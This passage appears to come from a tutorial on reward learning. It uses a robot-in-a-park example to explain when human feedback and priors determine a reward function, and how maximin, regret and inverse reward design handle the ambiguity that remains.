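The first two statements are inequalities, like hard preferences, and don't determine the size of the weight. They are enough to keep the robot on dry gravel when it has the choice, but not to settle how long a detour it should make to avoid a puddle. The third gives an exact figure, though few people could state such a ratio with confidence.

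People can also give a reason for a preference. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) combines such reasons with a learned model of the environment. Suppose the evaluator rejects a walk that has two more steps on gravel and one more in water than the alternative. If gravel is worth −0.5 per step, the preference alone implies only that water is worth less than +1, since the extra gravel could explain the rejection. If the evaluator adds that the water was the reason, the weight of water must be negative.

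The analyst can misinterpret a person's statement when translating it into reward weights. Someone who says that water is bad may be thinking of the pond, where the robot would sink, and not mind puddles. The analyst's linear feature would still lower the reward of wet gravel, and the robot would make pointless detours. Asking the person to compare wet and dry gravel would reveal the mistake. But if the analyst treats the statement as a strict rule, the true reward is no longer among the candidates, and the analyst would have to withdraw the rule before the comparison could help.

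### Prior knowledge about the reward

The analyst can also add assumptions from outside the feedback, such as that the reward depends only on certain known features. *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) shows that the rewards that remain possible are then those that both fit the demonstrations and can be written in terms of the features. Any other restriction on the set of candidate rewards works the same way.

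Rolland and colleagues give an example with a simulated company that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. With 400 states, determining the reward up to a constant requires a rank of 799, but two experts provide only 552. If the analyst assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the same two experts determine it exactly, including the constant. The assumption excludes, among other things, a separate bonus for times of high productivity. Such a bonus wouldn't affect the owners' behaviour, because their decisions don't change productivity.

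A less rigid option is a prior distribution, which makes some weights more probable than others without excluding any. Suppose the analyst believes before seeing any data that the weight of water is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 3, independently of the other weights. Comparisons of dry walks leave this distribution unchanged. The reward of wet gravel is then −0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 and a 20% chance of being positive. The robot can use this distribution to plan, but the prior doesn't determine the reward.

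Feedback on dry walks can change the estimate for water only if the prior links the weight of water to the weights of dry terrain. For example, suppose the prior mean is 0 for both gravel and water, the standard deviations are 1 for gravel and 3 for water, and the assumed correlation between the two weights is 0.8. Learning that gravel is worth −0.5 then shifts the expected weight of water to −1.2 and reduces its standard deviation to 1.8. The comparisons contain no information about water, so the whole shift comes from the assumed correlation.

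Enough feedback corrects a wrong prior, unless the prior gives the true value zero probability. Where feedback is missing, the error remains. If the analyst starts out believing that water is worth about +3, with a standard deviation of 1, a hundred comparisons of C with D would typically bring the estimate down to about −2.25, and a thousand to about −2.9. Without any comparisons that involve water, the estimate stays at +3.

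Some priors favour simple rewards. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies sparsity priors, which assume that most entries in the reward table are zero, and rank priors, which assume that a few underlying patterns generate the whole table. A sparsity prior can narrow the candidates considerably and still exclude the true reward. If the evaluator has compared only A, B and C, the analyst knows that grass is worth 1 more than gravel. In the sparsest explanations, either grass is worth 1 or gravel is worth −1, and everything else is worth nothing. Both are wrong, because none of the true weights is zero. Both also make water worth nothing, because the evaluator's answers can be explained without giving it a weight. If walk A were closed, a robot that used the first explanation would consider D as good as C and better than B or E, and might well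 end up in the pond.

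## Choosing what to do when several rewards remain possible

A robot that will get no more feedback still has to choose a walk, even if it doesn't know the weight of water. This ambiguity matters only if a different walk is best under some of the remaining rewards. Walk A has a return of 1, and walk D has a return of 0.5 plus the weight of water. If all five walks are available, A is therefore the best choice for every water weight below 0.5, and an engineer who is sure that water isn't pleasant needs no further feedback.

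### A test for harmless ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues consider feedback sufficient for a given use if any two reward functions that produce the same feedback also produce the same result. If we group reward functions first by the feedback they produce and then by the result they lead to, every feedback group must fit inside a single result group. Mathematicians say that the first grouping then refines the second, so this is a refinement criterion. In the park, comparisons of dry walks put all water weights in one feedback group, but weights on either side of 0.5 lead to different results. The feedback is therefore insufficient unless the engineer can rule out the higher weights.

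Most kinds of feedback, including noisy comparisons, exact returns and expert demonstrations, pass the test if the robot will act in the environment it was trained in. Hard preferences can fail it when outcomes are uncertain, as in the footbridge example.

This assumes that training finds the best policy. Skalse and colleagues point out that real algorithms often don't, so it may be prudent to require that the remaining rewards all rank every policy in the same order. Water weights of −3 and −1 both make A the best walk, but the first ranks B above D and the second ranks D above B. If training stops short of A, the robot could end up with B under the first weight and D under the second.

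### When the environment changes

A reward that works in one environment can fail in another even if both have the same states. In the footbridge example, the bridge is open half the time and the safe route is worth 1. The table compares the true rewards for the shortcut with two alternatives.

| Reward function | Bridge open | Bridge closed | Average if open 50% of the time | Average if open 90% of the time |
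|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| First alternative | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Second alternative | −12.9 | 15.9 | 1.5 | −10 |

An expert who maximises expected return would take the shortcut under all three reward functions, so demonstrations in the original park can't distinguish them. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution because it moves reward between the possible next states (S′) without changing the average. If someone then repairs the bridge so that it is open 90% of the time, the robot should still take the shortcut, but under either alternative reward function it would choose the safe route.

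Their Theorem 4.2 states that the average after the change can be any number. Let a and b be the rewards for an open and a closed bridge. To get an average of L in the new park, we need 0.5a + 0.5b = 1.5 and 0.9a + 0.1b = L. These two equations have a solution for every L because two different probability distributions are linearly independent. The same construction works simultaneously for every action whose outcome probabilities have changed. The theorem therefore applies to any feedback that depends only on the expected return of each action, which includes the usual models of expert demonstrations.

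The result relies on rewards that vary with the next state. If the reward can depend only on the current state and action, S′-redistribution is impossible. But the analyst would then give the shortcut a reward of 1.5 in both parks, although its true reward in the second is 2.7. Skalse and colleagues note that this restriction may or may not be warranted.

Noisy comparisons of trajectories avoid most of this problem, because the evaluator sees whether the robot got across. Under the true reward, the evaluator would usually prefer a successful crossing to the safe route, but under the second alternative they almost never would. Comparisons still do not determine the rewards of transitions that were impossible or unreachable during training, and a new environment may allow some of those. Demonstrations in several environments also help. Villin and colleagues prove that a reward learned this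 way carries over to an unseen environment, except for an error from the directions that none of the earlier environments covered.

### Putting a number on the ambiguity

The refinement criterion is either met or not met, and Lazzati and Metelli object in their paper on robustness that it therefore treats a tiny disagreement like a disastrous one. Suppose two reward functions remain possible. Under the first, action 1 is worth 1 and action 2 is worth 0. Under the second, action 1 is worth 0.99 and action 2 is worth 1. The best actions differ, so the criterion is not met, but a robot that takes action 1 loses at most 0.01.

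They propose to measure the loss instead. Let L(r, x) be the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. The analyst chooses the x that achieves

min over x of [max over feasible r of L(r, x)],

which is the smallest loss that the feedback can guarantee. Lazzati and Metelli call this number the uninformativeness of the feedback for the intended use. If it is too large, the analyst has to collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

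Their worked example is a simulated road with three lanes, where some squares contain a ball, a square or a triangle. A person called Alice values these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The analyst doesn't know these values and wants to estimate Alice's expected return from always steering right minus her expected return from always steering left. The feedback consists of one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. Among the reward functions that fit all six pieces of feedback, the difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02.

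If the analyst reports an estimate k, the error is at most the larger of k + 0.62 and 1.02 − k. This bound is smallest when the two are equal, so the best estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82. The true difference is 0.39, so the actual error is 0.19. An analyst who picked an arbitrary feasible reward might report 1.02 when the truth was −0.62, an error of 1.64.

The guarantee is valid but weak, since it doesn't even show which way Alice would rather steer. It can still inform a choice between the two policies. Always steering right could be up to 0.62 worse for her than always steering left, while always steering left could be up to 1.02 worse than always steering right.

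### Worst return or greatest regret

There is more than one way to plan for the worst case. Suppose only walks C and D are available, and the reward weight on water could be anything from −3 to +3. For a given reward, the regret of a walk is how far its return falls short of the best available walk's return.

| Walk | Return with water at −3 | Return with water at +3 | Worst return | Greatest regret |
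|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| D | −2.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |

The maximin rule selects C, the walk with the highest worst-case return. The minimax regret rule selects D, the walk with the lowest worst-case regret. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, although they agree only in special cases.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, favour regret over maximin. They argue that maximin leads to conservative policies because it prepares for the worst possible reward, whereas regret counts against a policy only if another policy would have done better under the same reward. Lazzati and Metelli's loss for planning is also a regret. In the park example, however, the regret rule sends the robot into the pond even though the true weight of water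 is −3.

Whether it does so depends on the assumed range. If the weight of water could be as low as −5, D's greatest regret would be 4.5 and both rules would choose C. The engineer has to supply this limit, because without any limits every policy could have an infinite loss. The choice also depends on the alternatives. If A is also available, its greatest regret is 2.5 and D's rises to 3.5, so the regret rule chooses A.

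A robot can reduce its greatest expected regret by choosing at random. If it takes D with 58% probability and C otherwise, that regret falls from 2.5 to about 1.5. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example where randomising also improves the worst return. One action is worth 1 under the first reward function and 0 under the second, and the other is worth 0 under the first and 1 under the second, so the best policy takes each action half the time. The guarantee applies only to the average, so it does not protect the robot from a single bad outcome that would destroy it.

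*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) considers a compromise. It describes picking any feasible reward as too optimistic and worst-case methods as potentially too conservative, and instead minimises the average loss. This is the same as planning with the average reward, because expected returns are linear in the reward. If all water weights from −3 to +3 are equally likely, the average is 0 and the robot chooses D, with an average return of 0.5. The difficulty is choosing a distribution to average over. Lazzati and Metelli show that weighting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally makes some policies more likely to be optimal than others before any data arrive, and they construct alternatives without this bias.

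For chatbots, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies the regret rule to rewards near the learned one. Developers set a limit on how far the true reward may differ from the learned one on each prompt. Raising the limit makes training rely less on the learned reward and guard more against its errors.

### Inverse reward design

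Even a reward that an engineer writes by hand can leave weights undetermined. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer who expects a robot to cross only grass and dirt on its way to a target. The engineer tests a reward function on that terrain without considering lava. A robot that optimizes the reward as written may drive through any lava it meets.

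Their solution is to treat the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wants. They assume that engineers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. If w̃ is the written weight vector and w the true one, then

P(w̃ given w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃),

where φ̃ is the average feature count of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training, and β represents how good the engineer is at designing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer w. With no lava in the training environment, the lava entry of φ̃ is zero for every reward the engineer could have written. The weight of lava therefore has no effect on the probability, and the robot's beliefs about it stay as they were in the prior.

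The robot draws a sample of reward weights from its updated beliefs and looks for a path with a high worst-case reward across the sample. In grid worlds with 5% lava, this method avoided lava much better than taking the written reward literally. It also worked when the robot had only 50 numerical measurements of each square and no lava indicator, provided the engineer's reward was a linear function of those measurements. All methods did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

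The method can also handle features that always occur together in training. In one test, two sensors gave matching readings on every training square, but later some squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The robot couldn't determine which sensor the engineer's reward was meant to follow, so it went to a target that registered as one on both sensors.

### Rewards need a reference point

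Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a flaw in the maximin rule that doesn't affect minimax regret. Comparisons determine returns only up to a constant, and the constant can differ between the remaining reward functions. Suppose that for each water weight we subtract D's return from every walk's return. No comparison changes, but D's return is now always 0 and C's ranges from −3.5 to 2.5. The maximin choice changes from C to D, while every regret stays the same.

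To apply maximin, the engineer must therefore choose something that counts as zero under every candidate reward. One option is the starting state, so that the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain. Another is the average behaviour from training, which worked best in the researchers' tests, probably because the new maps usually contained a path similar to those in the old maps. The researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

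The result also depends on whether the robot finds the worst weights for a whole path or separately for each step. Finding them for each step is more cautious, because it can combine one reward function's low value for lava with another's low value for grass. It was also more reliable in the tests. The researchers suggest this is because the sample then needs only one pessimistic weight vector for each kind of terrain, instead of a single vector that is pessimistic about all of them.

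### When caution blocks everything new

The main objection to this approach, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise themselves, is that a robot that avoids unfamiliar things will avoid lava but also "a giant pot of gold". If the weight of a new kind of ground could be anything from −10 to +10, the maximin rule treats every step on it as a loss of 10. If a park were repaved entirely with new stone, a robot that counts staying at the gate as zero would never leave the gate.

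Penalising uncertainty directly has the same drawback. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes a version in which the robot prefers actions whose rewards have low variance across the sampled weights. But the chance of a very high reward raises the variance as much as the chance of a very low one.

How much this matters depends on what the robot gives up by being cautious. Avoiding one unfamiliar patch is sensible if a mistake could destroy the robot and the detour is short. But if every route contains something new, standing still may be the worst option. Collecting more comparisons of dry walks reduces caution about sampling error, but not this kind of caution.

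### Asking before acting

The robot may be able to ask for help before it commits. Suppose an evaluator who makes no errors can compare C with D. The robot then knows which walk is better, so its greatest regret falls from 2.5 to 0, even though the exact weight of water is still unknown. If all water weights from −3 to +3 are equally likely, asking raises the expected return from 0.5 to about 1.02, so it is worthwhile if the penalty for asking is less than about 0.52.

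A robot that follows the maximin rule has no reason to ask. If water is worth −3, it will take C and get 0 with or without the answer, so asking doesn't improve its worst-case return. If asking reduces its return at all, the robot won't ask, so extreme caution can keep it from getting feedback that would make that caution unnecessary.

Regan and Boutilier use regret to choose the questions. Their simulated user says whether the reward for a given action in a given state is above some threshold, which halves the range of possible values. The computer finds the policy whose maximum regret is smallest, along with the rival policy that would beat it by the most. It then asks about a still-uncertain reward that one of these two policies collects often.

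One test used 20 random environments, each with 50 unknown rewards. On average, the method found a provably optimal policy in fewer than 100 questions, although the ranges of possible rewards still had 67.8% of their original total width. Always halving the widest range left only 15.6% of the width but reduced regret more slowly. A larger test involved dividing computing resources between two servers. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action. Finding the greatest regret exactly takes so much computing time that it is practical only for small problems. A faster approximation had an average error well under 10%.

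A robot that has asked only enough questions to make one decision may have to start again when its options change. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that low regret on one set of policies doesn't mean the person's values are known, and the regret guarantee generally doesn't carry over to another set. Its method therefore tries to learn each person's values accurately enough to reuse them when the available policies change. In the park, a robot that can't reach the pond can bring its regret to zero without asking about water, but it should still ask if the gardener is about to open a path there.
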